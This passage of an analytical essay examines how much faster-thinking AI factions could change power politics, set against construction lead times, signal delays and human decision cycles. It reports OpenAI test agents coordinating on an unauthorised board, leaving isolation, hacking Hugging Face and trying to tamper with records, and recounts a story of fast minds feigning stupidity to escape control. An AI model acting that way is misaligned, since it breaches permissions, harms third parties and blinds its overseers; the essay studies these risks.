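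It also helps if the factions can't change course quickly. Moving a training job takes seconds but building a data centre takes months, so a limit on construction should be easier to enforce than a limit on what existing machines run. The problem also doesn't arise when the evidence speeds up along with the factions. If they judge each other by messages or transactions that their own systems produce, they get as much evidence per subjective day at k = 1,000 as at k = 1.

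### An experiment with noisy prices

In 2009, Bigoni and colleagues tested whether people behave as the argument about false alarms predicts, using 96 participants at Tilburg University. Pairs of players acted as rival firms, each producing three or four units, and their expected profits matched the payoffs in the data centre agreement. Players saw only the market price. An extra unit lowered the price by 1, while random shocks had a standard deviation of 1.3.

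One group could change output every period, another every two periods and a third every three. In theory, cooperation was sustainable only in the two-period group. It would have been sustainable in all three if players could have seen each other's output, since δ ranged from 0.74 to 0.90.

Over the whole experiment, players cooperated 24.7% of the time in the fastest group, 25.4% in the middle group and 20.5% in the slowest. The differences were not statistically significant. But each player played seven games, each with a new partner, and the groups diverged with practice. The fastest group cooperated most at first. Cooperation then declined in the fastest and slowest groups but held up in the middle group. In the last two games the middle group cooperated most, as the theory predicts, though its lead over the fastest group was not statistically significant.

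These results support the theory only modestly, because each setting had just four independent groups of players and the predicted pattern appeared late. But they show fairly clearly that flexibility did not have the advantage it had in Friedman and Oprea's experiment, where players could see each other's moves.

Cooperation declined with repeated play, and fast minds can repeat a game quickly. The sessions took an hour and 45 minutes on average, which would be about six seconds for players at k = 1,000. If AI factions learned in the same way, a calendar week of cooperation could mean that they had found a lasting arrangement, but a calendar second would be very weak evidence of one because they might still be in their first game.

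### When one faction thinks faster

A balance is less secure if the factions think at different speeds. Suppose one runs at k = 1,000 and its rival at k = 100, and the faster one needs ten subjective years to raise its chance of winning from 0.4 to 0.7. If both discount by 5% per subjective year, the faster faction sees a gradual change that leaves plenty of time for deals. But its rival experiences the same change in one subjective year, which puts the attack condition at 0.265, above the threshold for war. Powell gives both sides the same discount rate, so this is only a rough extension of his model, but it suggests that a faster faction could provoke an attack without seeing why its rival was alarmed.

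Speed may also reward striking first. Powell lets a side's chance of winning rise by f if it attacks and fall by f if its rival does, and finds that peace breaks down between patient sides when

2f(1 − d) > d

With d = 0.2, peace breaks down if f exceeds 0.125. Two evenly matched factions would be unable to keep the peace if attacking first raised either one's chance of winning from 50% to 63%. A faction that could plan and launch an attack before its rival finished reading the first alarm might well have an advantage that large.

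Hanson expects bosses to run fast because speed gives them an edge in negotiation. The same edge gives each faction a reason to run faster than its rivals. In a post on his blog Overcoming Bias, he says that when ems of different speeds meet, the slower one would naturally be more transparent than the faster one. He expects faster ems to take roles dealing with outsiders, where toughness and opacity are useful. If so, each faction would negotiate with its rivals through the members who are hardest to read, which would make private information a bigger problem again.

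A slower faction could keep up during a meeting by moving temporarily to faster hardware. Overcoming Bias suggests that an em could do this to talk with a faster one, and that short bursts of speed might be cheap. The slower faction would still have less time to prepare unless it also paid for extra speed between meetings.

Concentrating speed at the top could also affect a faction's internal politics. The same post describes a hypothetical organisation with one very fast, rich boss who owns much of it, and whose managers submit to having their feelings inspected. Powell separately models a government that risks a foreign war because winning would help it stay in office. The temptation grows with the value of being in charge. A leader who owns most of the faction would lose a lot if replaced, and so might choose a war that was bad for the faction as a whole.

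Factions that fear falling behind may all buy more speed. Sandberg notes that in financial markets an agent that reacts faster than the others can sometimes take all the gains, which gives everyone a reason to accelerate even if it requires sacrifices. Keeping the peace then takes more resources. Powell argues that states may prefer war when deterring an attack would take more resources over the long term than they expect to lose by trying to remove the threat. In the example above, war destroys a fifth of everything to come. If two factions had to spend more than a fifth of it just to match each other's speed, they would lose less in total by fighting, provided the winner could then stop spending. In a balance among three factions, the winner could not stop, because it would still have to keep pace with the third.

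## What in AI power politics cannot be hurried by faster thinking?

The speed of a shift in power affects whether it leads to war, and faster thinking speeds up only some shifts. A faction that thinks a thousand times as fast can work out a better plan a thousand times sooner, but if it needs more computing power, it still has to wait for a building, an electricity supply and chips, which can take from a few months to five years.

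Most projects combine thought and physical work. Suppose a project needs W years of thinking, followed by P years of physical work that thinking can't shorten. In calendar years it takes

T = P + W/k

If the project needs ten years of design and two of construction, it takes twelve years at k = 1, two and a half at k = 20, and two years and four days at k = 1,000. Raising k further can save at most those four days.

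Amdahl's law applies here too, with physical work limiting the speedup as steps that processors can't share do in computing. *The Hyperbolic Time Chamber & Brain Emulation* applies the law to a device from an anime series that gives its users extra time to think. The essay finds that people would have surprisingly few good uses for the device, partly because of such limits, but argues that an AI would avoid most of the other drawbacks and could use the extra time quite well.

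### Buildings, electricity and chips

Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025) covers thirteen large American sites. Among the sites it tracked, the time from the start of construction to one gigawatt of power (enough for about a million homes) ranged from 1 to 3.6 years.

Getting electricity to a data center can take longer than constructing the building. *How Long Does It Take to Power a Data Center?* (Lovely, 2026) puts construction of the shell at 18 to 24 months in most American markets and cites an average wait of four years for power. A faction could build its own gas-fired power station, but turbines are also scarce. In S&P Global's *Mitsubishi Power gas turbine orders stretch to 2030 amid AI, security demand* (2026), a company executive describes delivery times of five years. The trade site EUCI puts the wait at Siemens Energy at about three years, although S&P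 Global reported in June that Siemens Energy's order book was full until fiscal 2028.

Chip plants take the longest to build or upgrade. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* estimates that a major upgrade takes about two years and a new cutting-edge plant four to five. The table converts these waits into subjective time, with k = 20 representing today's systems.

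| Project | Calendar time | At k = 20 | At k = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data centre | 1 to 2 years | 20 to 40 years | 1,000 to 2,000 years |
| Major upgrade of a chip plant | 2 years | 40 years | 2,000 years |
| Large power station | 2 to 3 years | 40 to 60 years | 2,000 to 3,000 years |
| Average American wait for power | 4 years | 80 years | 4,000 years |
| New cutting-edge chip plant | 4 to 5 years | 80 to 100 years | 4,000 to 5,000 years |

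Money and good planning can shorten the physical work. xAI built its Colossus data centre in 122 days, when Epoch AI would expect a project of that size to take two years. That is a sixfold speedup, but a thousandfold speedup would have finished the building in under eighteen hours. Robots and better designs might cut the time further, though Epoch AI calls this very speculative. In *The Age of Em*, Hanson applies a similar limit to whole economies, saying that the speed of ems should not much increase growth.

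At k = 1,000, a build that takes one calendar year lasts 1,000 subjective years for the faction that ordered it. If the faction's alliances lasted as long in subjective time as the average past empire, four or five would form and end in succession before the machines were running.

Rivals would also notice the construction before it was finished. The cooling equipment of a large data centre is hard to hide, and Epoch AI estimates a site's power from satellite pictures of it. Epoch AI notes that low-resolution pictures are available roughly every three days, weather permitting. Three days is about eight subjective years at k = 1,000, but rivals would still get about 120 pictures during a one-year build. Under Powell's condition for a preventive attack, such a long warning could lead to gradual concessions or to an early war, depending on how the factions discount the future.

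These delays limit the world's total stock of computing power, but control of existing machines can shift much faster. Cloud companies rent out hundreds or a few thousand chips at a time, and Google Cloud takes some reservations as little as six hours ahead, or about eight subjective months at k = 1,000. Buying tens of thousands of chips takes about half a year. A faction that wants computing power quickly therefore has a reason to rent, buy or steal existing machines rather than wait for new ones to be built.

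### Training, experiments and transport

Training a new AI model also takes calendar time. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) report in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* that training runs can take three months or more. At k = 1,000, three months is 250 subjective years. The length of a run depends on how fast the chips can calculate, so faster thinking shortens it only by leading to a method that needs fewer calculations. Faster thinking could even lengthen the run if the faction's minds occupy chips that the training could use. Developers can avoid some of the wait by repeatedly improving the same model after its main training, but Chan and colleagues say it is unclear how far this can go.

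Biology experiments often have to wait for something to grow. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* mentions that fruit flies in ideal conditions can double their total mass in less than a week, and one bacterium in less than ten minutes. At k = 1,000, those limits are nineteen subjective years and one subjective week. A faction could work through many theories while it waited, but the next generation of flies would not arrive any sooner.

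MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest some ways round this, such as running simulations, reusing old data and designing each experiment with extreme care. In their model, making research ten times faster takes about 22 times as much thinking if laboratories, equipment and physical labour grow in step, and about 80 times as much if they stay fixed. The model assumes that more thinking can always make up for a shortage of these resources, which seems doubtful for a drug trial in which patients have to be on the drug for a year.

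Physical delay can also favour attack over defence. Chan and colleagues give the example of viruses and vaccines. AI could speed up the design of both, but a virus copies and spreads itself, while people have to manufacture a vaccine and give it to one person at a time.

Faster thinking does not make heavy equipment move faster. A ship sailing at 20 knots takes about twelve days to cover the 10,500 kilometres from Taiwan to California, or 32 subjective years at k = 1,000. Sandberg points out that response time is proportional to size in many physical systems, so large machines are also slow to react after they arrive. Hanson expects faster ems to use smaller bodies, and estimates that the natural body for an em at k = 1,000 is a millimetre tall. AI factions might likewise prefer swarms of small machines to tanks, but the swarms would still need time to travel.

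### How large can a fast polity be?

Signals are the fastest things a faction can send, and they can hardly get any faster. They travel through optical fibre at about 70% of the speed of light, so a message from New York to Singapore and the reply take about 150 milliseconds even over a direct cable. People barely notice this delay, but for an AI the subjective delay grows in proportion to k.

Ems at k = 1,000 that tolerated a pause of only a tenth of a second had to stay within 15 kilometres of one another. For any tolerance τ and signal speed v, the limit is

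D = vτ/(2k)

The last column of the table allows two subjective seconds, the limit that the writer Keith Henson uses for comfortable conversation.

| k | Round trip, New York to Singapore | Greatest distance for conversation |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.15 seconds | Anywhere on Earth |
| 20 | 3 seconds | 10,500 km |
| 1,000 | 2.5 minutes | 210 km |
| 1,000,000 | 42 hours | 210 metres |

In *Transhumanism and the Human Expansion into Space*, Henson writes that a signal's round trip to the far side of the Earth would take three subjective days for a mind running a million times faster than a human's. The forum post *Subjective Relativity, Time Dilation and Divergence* points out that light would then cover only 300 metres per subjective second, roughly the speed of an airliner.

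Henson infers that very fast minds would split into separate cultures, each a few hundred metres across and with up to 28 million members. He compares them to the Roman Empire, which he says broke up partly because its communications failed. Hanson replies in the blog post *Henson On Ems* that people had integrated cultures when messages took weeks, and that they have many cultures now even though anyone can talk to anyone almost instantly. Hanson's argument seems stronger. A 42-hour wait for an answer would ruin a conversation, but it would have been fast for Roman mail.

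Moving forces is a bigger problem for fast factions than sending messages. Sandberg's example of an empire that loses a province because its army arrives too late fits them well. Suppose that rebels in a faction's Singapore data centre need one subjective month to entrench themselves. At k = 1,000, a month passes in 44 minutes. In that time, headquarters in New York could send its loyalists about 17,500 messages, waiting for each answer before sending the next. Soldiers or technicians flying out would take about eighteen hours, or two subjective years, and would arrive long after the rebels were entrenched. Even at k = 1,000,000, when the month lasts 2.6 seconds, there would be time for seventeen exchanges but not for a flight.

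Sandberg's remedy is to give local governors the power to respond. An AI faction could station a copy of its leader at every site, which no emperor could do. The copies would start out identical, but at k = 1,000 each would gain 2.7 years of separate experience for every day they were out of touch. A faction spread across the world would have to devote much of its communication to keeping its governors in agreement.

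Hanson thinks that cities and firms would trade speed against size. As they spread over a larger area, their fastest members would tend to slow down so that they could talk with more colleagues without noticeable delays. He expects speeds to cluster at levels about a factor of eight apart, possibly with separate districts for each. By the two-second rule, a council with members in New York and Singapore could converse comfortably only up to k = 13, while one that met in a single building could run at k = 1,000,000.

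Distance adds relatively little delay for present systems. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers* explains that models take orders of magnitude longer to process a request than data takes to cross the globe.

### A missile in flight

A faction that keeps its fastest minds in one city is easier to destroy, but fast minds would have a lot of subjective time to deal with a missile already on its way. Sandberg puts the flight time between Moscow and Washington at about 30 minutes, just about enough for human leaders to make a telephone call. At k = 1,000, the flight would last three subjective weeks. Before impact, two factions that far apart could exchange some 24,000 messages in turn, offer terms, check them with allies and change their minds. The flight between Islamabad and Delhi takes five minutes, or three and a half subjective days at the same speed. At k = 20, the longer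 flight would last ten subjective hours and the shorter one an hour and forty minutes.

The extra time is less useful if the facts are in doubt. Sandberg notes that a decision has to wait until there is enough information to justify it. If a radar swept the sky every ten seconds, an analyst at k = 1,000 would wait nearly three subjective hours for each new reading. The whole flight would provide 180 readings, and more thinking would not add to them.

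A threatened faction could use the time to escape. Copying a one-terabyte model over a ten-gigabit link takes about thirteen minutes. The faction couldn't take its chips with it, so it would survive as a political force only if it had machines elsewhere.

Missiles lose much of their surprise when the defenders think fast, but computer intrusion doesn't. Malicious code could travel from Moscow to Washington in about 37 milliseconds, which is 37 subjective seconds for defenders who think 1,000 times faster than humans (k = 1,000). If fast factions gain an advantage by striking first, it is more likely to come from cyberattacks than from missiles.

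### New models and political generations

Training time limits how often a faction can replace its main model, the closest thing it has to a royal succession. Back-to-back three-month training runs would produce a new generation every 250 subjective years at k = 1,000 and every five at k = 20. Repeated small updates would make the succession gradual, like turnover in a legislature where only some members face election each year.

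A change in which company's model tops a league table should not count as a change of government. Suppose the top place changed hands every two calendar months. At k = 20, each leader would hold it for three years and four months of subjective time, a little less than an American presidential term. Two calendar years would contain twelve such terms, but a data centre begun at the start might only just have opened.

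Capability rank is a poor measure of political power. Claude Opus 5.5 scores five points more than GPT-6 Astra on Artificial Analysis's index, but that lead doesn't give Anthropic authority over OpenAI. The quantity of thinking matters as well as its quality. Chan and colleagues estimate that if AI systems became expert researchers at today's running costs, a single leading developer's chips could support the equivalent of millions of top human researchers. A faction with a slightly weaker model but three times the chips could easily be more powerful.

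League tables also leave out much of what a faction would use in a struggle. Companies use new systems internally before they release them, so the strongest model may not be listed. A general score can hide a decisive advantage in one field, such as breaking into computers. Rankings also don't measure who owns the buildings a model runs in, which officials trust it or how many businesses would stop working without it, all of which usually change more slowly than the rankings.

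### Power without construction

The best objection to giving construction so much weight is that a faction could win without building anything, by improving its software, persuading people to side with it or taking over machines that others have built.

Chan and colleagues take the software route seriously. Better AI systems can start work on their successors almost immediately, whereas new hardware usually needs years of manufacturing and construction. Whether progress speeds up depends on what they call the returns to research effort, r. If r is below 1, the difficulty of finding new ideas grows faster than the automated research force, and progress slows. If r is 1, progress continues at the same rate, and above 1 it accelerates. They cite estimates of 1.2 to 1.9 for three areas of AI research. If AI did all the research, r stayed in that range and nothing else got in the way, progress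 would become ten times as fast within about a year and a half. A year's worth of progress at today's pace would then take about five weeks, while a data centre begun at the start of that year and a half might still be under construction.

Chips could get in the way, because researchers need them to run experiments. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) sets out when software alone could produce explosive growth:

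| How well thinking can replace computing power | Condition for explosive growth |
|---|---|
| Poorly (σ < 1) | φ > 1 |
| Moderately (σ = 1) | φ + (1 − γ)λ > 1 |
| Well (σ > 1) | φ + λ > 1 |

Here σ measures how easily thinking can replace computing power in research, φ how much past progress helps or hinders further progress, λ how well extra research effort pays off, and γ how much weight computing power has in that effort. With invented values of φ = 0.5, λ = 0.75 and γ = 0.3, the sums in the lower two rows are 1.025 and 1.25. Both are above 1, so growth explodes. Growth doesn't explode in the top row because φ is below 1, and a million extra researchers would have to share the same chips. If φ were above 1, a fixed number of human researchers could set off the explosion without AI, and this hasn't happened.

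The evidence on σ is mixed. If experiments have to grow along with the largest training runs, Chan and colleagues think the limited data available rule out an explosion driven by software alone. But researchers can already extrapolate from some very small experiments, and they might get better at it.

Intrusion is harder to dismiss because it has already happened. Chan and colleagues describe an incident this year in which OpenAI set roughly 1,200 agents to work on security tests, each supposedly in isolation. The agents coordinated through a makeshift message board, got onto the internet without permission, broke into the AI company Hugging Face and tried to tamper with records of what they had done. None of this required physical construction. The agents obtained private information but no lasting control of anything, though Chan and colleagues warn that more capable systems might form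 persistent networks outside their operators' machines. They also think a state could turn a modest lead in cyberspace into a decisive one. However, defenders can use AI too, and they might keep pace with attackers in purely digital conflicts.

Faster thinking can only partly speed up persuasion. A faction could address a million people at once, and it could win over another AI system at machine speed. Chan and colleagues worry about targeted persuasion of key decision-makers. As long as those decision-makers are human, each of them needs time to read the message, sleep on it and perhaps talk to colleagues. In the longer run, a faction that ran the machinery of a state would need to persuade fewer people.

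### Software growth and industrial growth

MacAskill and Moorhouse distinguish two feedback loops that help sort these cases. In the software loop, AI systems improve AI software, which makes them better at improving it. This can go quickly, but the available hardware must eventually limit it. In the industrial loop, AI systems and robots build factories, power stations and chips, which produce more AI systems and robots. This loop can continue until natural resources run short, and growth should speed up along the way because a larger population of AIs also finds more efficient methods.

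The industrial loop is slow to begin with. MacAskill and Moorhouse give lead times of one to three years for power stations and high-tech factories, although Tesla built its Shanghai car plant in ten months. In their example, automated factories can build an equal number of new factories in two years, and three-quarters of them are assigned to do so. The number of factories then grows by 75% every two years and doubles in about two and a half years, or 2,500 subjective years at k = 1,000.

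The two loops produce different kinds of advantage. Suppose two factions have equal numbers of chips and one finds an algorithm that makes each of its chips four times as useful. It becomes four times as strong within days, but it loses the advantage just as fast if its rival steals the algorithm or works it out independently. Building four times as many chips takes years, and a rival can't catch up by copying a file. Industrial leads are therefore slower to appear and harder to erase. A software lead can still be decisive if the leader uses it in time, for example to seize the other side's data centres.

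For shifts that rest on construction, the calendar gives the date, and subjective time measures how much politics takes place before it. Multiplying the formula for a project's length by k gives the subjective wait:

kT = kP + W

If design takes ten subjective years, building takes two calendar years and k = 1,000, the factions live through 2,010 subjective years before the balance changes, 2,000 of them during construction. Doubling k would bring the change forward by less than two days but almost double the subjective time the factions live through before it.

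A shift that needs only thought has P = 0. It arrives after ten subjective years at any thinking speed, which is less than four calendar days at k = 1,000. Nobody can give it a calendar date without knowing both how much thinking it takes and how fast the factions think. Many software advances fall in between, because they need a training run as well as thought. If the run takes three months, the same ten years of thought would change the balance after about three months and four days.

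## Why is human ability to react tied to calendar time?

People may have years to respond to a shift in power that requires construction, but just days if it requires only thought. In both cases, they can respond only at human speed.

The argument for measuring human reaction in calendar time has three premises. People think, talk and sleep at a rate that nobody can change much. Institutions string many of these steps together and add fixed schedules of their own. And faster thinking by machines gives people no extra steps. If all three hold, what people can do about a change depends on how many decisions they can complete before it becomes irreversible:

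number of human moves = R / c

R, the reaction window, is the calendar time between when people could detect a change and when they can no longer reverse it. c, the decision cycle, is the time people need to notice a change, decide and act. The speed-up factor k doesn't appear in the formula.

For k = 1,000, an order among AI factions would last an estimated 80 days if it were as fragile per subjective year as past empires. If people understood what was happening from the first day and needed 30 days for each decision, they could complete two decisions and most of a third in that time. A faction that made one decision per subjective day would make 80,000 decisions.

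### What fills a decision cycle

In many activities, people need at least about a second to notice a signal and physically respond to it, which is about 17 subjective minutes for an AI at k = 1,000. Johnson, Zhao and colleagues (2012), in *Financial black swans driven by ultrafast machine ecology*, cite research showing that a chess grandmaster takes about 650 milliseconds just to realise that her king is in checkmate.

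Governments take far longer to react, because officials have to read each other's work and reach agreement, and they stop work at night. The law also requires some delays. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, by MacAskill and Moorhouse, gives the example of the American Food and Drug Administration, which has to announce advisory committee meetings at least 15 calendar days ahead. The meeting on emergency authorisation of the Pfizer-BioNTech vaccine took place almost a month after the trial results were announced, and the paper suggests that the notice rule may have been one reason.

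Fifteen one-day steps plus a 15-day notice period make a 30-day cycle. Even if the officials could do their part instantly, the notice period would still limit them to five moves in 80 days. The table compares several human processes with the 80-day order.

| Process | Calendar time | Times it fits into 80 days | Subjective time at k = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast physical reaction | 1 second | 6.9 million | 17 minutes |
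| Cuban missile crisis | 13 days | 6 | 36 years |
| Notice of an advisory meeting | 15 days | 5 | 41 years |
| Decision in the example | 30 days | 2 | 82 years |
| American presidential term | 4 years | 0 | 4,000 years |

People can hurry in an emergency, so c is not fixed. But hurrying can make decisions worse. Robert F. Kennedy, who took part in the negotiations over the Cuban missile crisis, wrote that if the Americans had had to decide within 24 hours, their course would have been "quite different and filled with far more risks". This is only one participant's recollection, but it concerns the kind of decision at issue here. Sandberg describes a similar conflict for drone pilots. As the rest of the system gets faster, the pilot becomes its slowest part, yet thinking through whether a strike is morally right still takes time.

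### A century of change at 100 minutes a day

MacAskill and Moorhouse use the term "asymmetric acceleration" for a period in which technology speeds up while people and their institutions do not. They first imagine the twentieth century running ten times as fast. In this version, the discovery of nuclear fission and the first test of an atomic bomb are about 200 days apart. The Cuban missile crisis lasts 31 hours, and President Kennedy has 20 minutes to decide how to answer Khrushchev's ultimatum. Vasily Arkhipov, a Soviet submarine officer, has less than an hour to talk his captain out of launching a nuclear torpedo.

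Speeding everything up equally would change nothing, so MacAskill and Moorhouse offer a second scenario. The century from 1925 to 2025 brings the same technological change over the same hundred years, but everyone is awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day, a tenth of a waking day of 16 hours and 40 minutes. By the same arithmetic, a hundredfold acceleration would leave people ten minutes a day, and a thousandfold acceleration would leave them one.

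The factor of ten measures the speedup in technological progress, not k. AI systems with a k of 1,000 might speed up technology only tenfold if most of the work consisted of slow experiments. People would then have the equivalent of 100 minutes a day to deal with new inventions, but only one minute a day to follow what the factions said to one another.

This picture probably exaggerates the difficulty of reacting to many technologies, because their spread depends on people. People have to buy cars, learn to drive and vote for roads, so a population awake for 100 minutes a day would also have taken up driving more slowly. The danger is greatest when a change needs little human participation. Bargains and attacks among AI factions may be changes of this kind, since they can happen before people understand them.

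MacAskill and Moorhouse expect good AI advisers to help, but think the speed of human brains and institutional schedules would still limit good decision-making. They don't claim that a faster century would be worse overall.

### Three days for the slow side

Eliezer Yudkowsky's short story *That Alien Message* (2008) takes the difference in speed to an extreme. Humanity discovers that its universe is a simulation running on a computer in a larger universe. The aliens outside are trying to communicate by sending pictures, one of which arrives every ten years as a pattern of flickering stars. The events of the story last three days for the aliens and half a billion years for the humans, which gives the humans a k of about 60 billion.

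The humans spend half an hour of alien time, about three and a half million years of their own, studying the aliens' psychology and persuading them to provide an internet connection. Later they trick an alien into mixing some vials that arrive by post, and the mixture assembles itself into tiny machines that act for the humans in the outer world. For the aliens, an experiment that seemed to be going well ends in the loss of control before the week is out.

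An alien committee that met every day could have made three decisions in that time, but it makes none because the humans pretend to be stupid and give it no reason to worry. The reaction window starts only when the slow side could detect a change, so successful deception can reduce R to zero however long the events take. Humans who were slower but equally secretive might also have succeeded.

Yudkowsky's story is a poor test of speed alone because he makes the humans far more intelligent than the aliens as well as faster, and his stated moral is about how much a superintelligence could infer from very little data. He also shows a limit on speed, since the humans have to wait ten years for every picture. Most of them spend that time in cold storage while a crew of nine runs the Earth.

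### Crashes shorter than a reaction

Some stock market events finish before anyone can respond. Johnson and colleagues searched millisecond-accurate price records from 2006 to 2011 for sudden crashes and spikes. They defined a crash as a price ticking down at least ten times before ticking up and losing more than 0.8% of its value, all in under 1.5 seconds. A spike was the same in the other direction. They found 18,520 events, at least a dozen per trading day. Events lasting 100 to 200 milliseconds were about ten times as common as those lasting 900 to 1,000, and one crash took only 25 milliseconds.

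The distribution of crash and spike sizes changed near the limits of human reaction time. The sizes of events longer than a second followed a power law, as price movements also do over much longer periods. The pattern broke down when Johnson and colleagues included shorter events, starting at about 650 milliseconds for crashes and 950 for spikes. They interpret this as a transition from a market in which both people and machines move prices to one in which only machines do.

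In their model, crowding causes the crashes. An algorithm that must act within milliseconds has to be simple, so there are fewer possible strategies than traders. Many algorithms then happen to use the same strategy, and their orders push the price in the same direction. The version published in *Scientific Reports*, *Abrupt rise of new machine ecology beyond human response time* (2013), concludes that a faster system can behave in new ways, not just do the same things sooner.

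If that were true of AI politics, an order at k = 1,000 might have a different history from one at k = 1, not just the same history in a thousandth of the time. But in this model, greater speed requires greater simplicity. A faction could avoid that tradeoff by running the same minds on faster hardware, but not by switching to smaller, quicker models.

Later evidence casts doubt on crowding as the cause. In *Ultrafast Extreme Events*, Henrichs, Heckens and Guhr (2025) used almost the same definition and found 526 events in 2014 and 1,461 in 2021, in samples of 100 heavily traded American stocks. A third of the 2021 events occurred on 28 January, during a trading frenzy in which investors who had bet on falling prices had to buy shares back. In both years, the gap between the best buying and selling prices tended to widen just before an event, and the largest price jumps coincided with small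 trading volumes.

Henrichs and colleagues infer that traders had cancelled orders, leaving so few to trade against that an ordinary order could move the price a long way. People can cancel orders as well as machines can, so the mix of people and machines need not matter. This explanation weakens the case for a special all-machine phase. Whatever the cause, no human trader could have stepped in during a crash that lasted 25 milliseconds.

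The reaction window, however, extends well beyond the crash itself. A price that falls in 25 milliseconds can rise again a minute later, and regulators have years to change the rules. People cannot intervene during such a fast event, but most of the damage is small and they can repair it afterwards. These crashes would be a closer parallel to a struggle for power if they decided who owned the exchange.

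Speed also puts pressure on the people and machines taking part. Sandberg recalls that oil prices jumped in 2013 after the Israeli military posted a tweet commemorating the 1973 Yom Kippur war. Traders who stopped to check whether a new war had started would have been too late, and once the price was moving, they could no longer profit by acting on the truth alone.

### When opinion moves faster than institutions

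A gap in speed can cause trouble even when everyone involved is human. The physicist Claudius Gros (2017), in *Entrenched time delays versus accelerating opinion dynamics*, models a democracy whose institutions respond to what voters wanted some years ago. D stands for the state of the democracy, V for the voters' values and T for the delay:

T_D × dD/dt = V(t − T) − D(t)

T_V × dV/dt = σ(D(t)) − V(t)

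In the first equation, institutions move towards the demands that voters expressed T years earlier, and T_D sets how quickly institutions adapt. In the second, voters respond to the current state of the democracy. The function σ falls as D rises, so the more participation people have, the less extra participation they want. The parameter β measures how sharply voters react, and the response time of opinion is 2T_V/β.

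Gros sets T and T_D at four years and T_V at 15. When voters react mildly, with β = 5, the system settles down after a disturbance. At β = 20 it never does. Institutions keep correcting for demands voters no longer have, and the system oscillates with a period of about 24.5 years. The system stops settling down above about β = 11.4, but recovery slows well before that. At β = 7.5 it already takes about three decades to recover from a shock.

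Sandberg makes the same point about steering a boat. If the person steering reacts too slowly, each correction comes after the boat has started to turn the other way, so it makes the swing larger.

To estimate when real democracies become unstable, Gros spreads the delay out, so that institutions respond more to recent demands than to old ones. If the average delay is four years, instability begins once opinion responds in less than about 15 months. If the average delay is one year, the threshold falls to about seven months.

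Whether a democracy is stable depends on how long the delay is compared with the pace of opinion. Gros shows this most clearly for a case in which the delay is fixed and institutions adapt at once when it ends. The critical value of β then depends only on the ratio T/T_V. With T_V at 15 years, solving Gros's equation gives a threshold response time of about 2.3 years for a four-year delay and a little over seven months for a one-year delay. A democracy where opinion responds in two years is therefore unstable with a four-year delay but stable with a one-year delay.

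This suggests that if AI politics sped up, human institutions could lose control of it without becoming any slower themselves. The suggestion is tentative, because nobody has fitted the model to AI systems and the evidence for the original version is thin. Gros points to Australian surveys in which people's values have oscillated with a period of about twenty years, but says that a proper test would need much more data. The result also depends on the form of the delay. If institutions adapt immediately and the delay is spread out in the way he uses for real democracies, the instability disappears. Even when a democracy in the model is unstable, it keeps cycling and doesn't collapse.

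### The Hugging Face break-in

The break-in by OpenAI's agents at Hugging Face in July 2026 is an example of AI systems acting faster than the people responsible for them. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes how the agents coordinated the hack over several days on an unauthorised shared message board. According to the Reuters report by Satter, Seetharaman and Cai, *Its AI agent spent days hacking a company*, OpenAI's technology first tried to get out of its test environment around 9 July, and the intrusion lasted from 11 to 13 July. OpenAI traced the attack to its own system only after Hugging Face announced on 16 July that an autonomous AI system had attacked it. The two companies first spoke about it on or around 20 July, and OpenAI told the public the next day.

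The companies first spoke nine days after the intrusion began, or about six subjective months at k = 20. If those nine days are OpenAI's decision cycle and the three days of the intrusion are its reaction window, OpenAI didn't have time to make a single move.

That calculation makes people look more helpless than they were. Satter and colleagues report that the threat was over and the FBI knew of it well before OpenAI noticed, so other people had reacted sooner. OpenAI also took most of its nine days to notice rather than to deliberate. Nothing about the human brain requires noticing to take a week, and better monitoring could have shortened the delay. OpenAI told Reuters that the report contained several inaccuracies but did not specify them.

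The episode is evidence of how long one company took to find out what its own systems had done, which is the first part of any decision cycle. It was not a political order, since the agents were working on a security test and no rival factions had settled on rules or a balance of power.

### Does calendar time alone decide?

The formula R/c leaves out k. Once the window is fixed, the number of moves people can make depends on calendar time alone, but how much those moves achieve does not.

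One reason is that k can change how much time people have to react. If a shift in power depends on two years of construction, people have time for 24 decisions of 30 days each, however fast AIs think. If it depends on ten subjective years of thought, they have time for six such decisions at k = 20 and none at k = 1,000. These figures assume that people can detect the shift when it begins, which is easier for construction than for thought.

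The other reason applies even when the window stays the same length. A decision rests on what people knew when they began to make it, and the world has moved on by the time it takes effect. Sandberg describes this as controlling a system with old data. In subjective time, the data are kc old. If a fact about the factions lasts L subjective years on average and is equally likely to change at any time, the chance that it still holds when the decision takes effect is

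e^(−kc/L)

Suppose a government learns that two of three factions have formed an alliance, and spends 30 days preparing an offer to the third. Alliances last ten subjective years on average, and the window is 80 days, so the government has time for two full moves in every row of the table.

| k | Faction moves in 80 days | Subjective age of the government's information | Chance that the alliance still exists |
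|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80 | 30 days | 99% |
| 20 | 1,600 | 1 year 8 months | 85% |
| 40 | 3,200 | 3 years 3 months | 72% |
| 1,000 | 80,000 | 82 years | 0.03% |

The offer would probably still make sense at today's speeds, but at k = 1,000 the government would almost certainly be responding to an alliance that had broken up generations earlier, and its offer might strengthen the wrong side. To do as well at k = 1,000 as it does at k = 40, the government would have to notice, decide and act within about 29 hours.

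People can therefore make twice as many moves if the calendar time R doubles. Doubling k gives the factions more subjective time without letting people make any more moves, so each move is more likely to come too late, unless people can get some of that extra thinking done on their behalf.

Human decisions should hold up best when they concern things that change in calendar time, and worst when they depend on current alliances. A refusal to connect a new data centre to the grid doesn't become outdated when the factions change partners, because the building still needs electricity. The same goes for rules about chip factories or cables. A very stable order would also help. If alliances lasted a thousand subjective years, the government's information at k = 1,000 would still have a 92% chance of being correct after 30 days.

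The delay also affects what the factions want from people. Sandberg points out that the slowest participant sets the speed of any interaction, which gives fast systems a reason to deal mainly with one another. A faction at k = 1,000 that asked a government for permission would wait 82 subjective years for a 30-day answer. It might look for a way to do without permission, or offer a great deal for a quicker reply. A government that controls the electricity supply can make the faction wait, at least until it has built or taken over another source.

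## Can people gain time by delegating, deciding in advance or slowing the machines?

People can complete more decisions before a change becomes irreversible only by shortening their decision cycle or lengthening the reaction window. AI assistants can shorten the cycle by doing part of the work at machine speed, and rules agreed in advance can shorten it by removing the deliberation. Slowing the machines can lengthen the window.

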